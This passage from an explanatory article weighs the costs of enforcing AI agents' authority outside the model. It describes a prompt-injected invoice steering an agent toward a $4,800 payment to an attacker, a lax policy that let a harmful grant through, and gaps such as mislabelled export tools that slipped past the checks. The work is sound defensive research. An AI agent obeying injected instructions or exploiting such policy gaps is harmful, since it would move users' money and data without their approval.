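In another of the twelve tests, He and Yu gave the system a deliberately lax policy, and it signed an exact grant for a harmful action and carried it out. If the trusted software checked only Maya's general limit, it would also sign a grant for $4,800 to the attacker's account, and the gateway would then protect that payment from alteration. The software therefore has to compare the proposal with what Maya approved before B read the invoice. It also has to detect when two proposals concern the same invoice, because KedgeFlow treats two grants as unrelated.

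### What the checks cost

Added delay is the smallest drawback of checking authority outside the model, since a single model call often takes seconds. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took 2.6 microseconds per decision, and 99% of decisions in Muruaga's system took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, though both figures exclude network time. Santos-Grueiro measured 47 to 57 milliseconds for a complete path in which a reservation passed between two services.

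Writing the policy takes far more effort, and a small omission can let attacks through. Muruaga needed between three and nine forbidden pairs for each area of work, plus up to eight longer sequences. Removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Somebody also has to classify every tool correctly. In another benchmark, two tools for exporting data got past the checks because they were labelled as tools for writing.

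The checks also block legitimate work. With Muruaga's checks in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person granted the approvals the system requested. In banking, one of the worst-affected areas, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with those approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to one version of a whole record, so a change to an irrelevant field was enough to block a valid write. Too many such refusals will tempt a company to loosen the policy, but for routine payments it would do better to write conditions tied only to the payee, account and amount.

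The enforcement point reduces privacy because it receives details of who asked for each payment, who got the money and often why. Muruaga's log stores the person, the action and its values, and each entry contains a hash of the one before. The hashes make tampering evident, but they also prevent the company from deleting Maya's details without breaking the chain. Storing the details elsewhere and keeping only a digest in the log would ease this problem.

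The enforcement point is also an obvious target, and all three designs assume that no attacker controls it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has the same weakness as macaroons, because anyone who steals the secret for checking tokens can also forge them. Public-key signatures would let the company keep the signing key on a separate machine from the software that handles requests. An attacker who took over KedgeFlow's gateway could still use its access to the bank, so the bank should enforce its own limit. None of these designs can restrain an action that bypasses the enforcement point.

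Muruaga's system refuses every action when the log is unavailable, and KedgeFlow refuses new requests when its shared store or credential service is down. This is the right default for payments, but it means that anyone who can overload one of those services can stop the whole company from paying its suppliers, even without breaking into the system.
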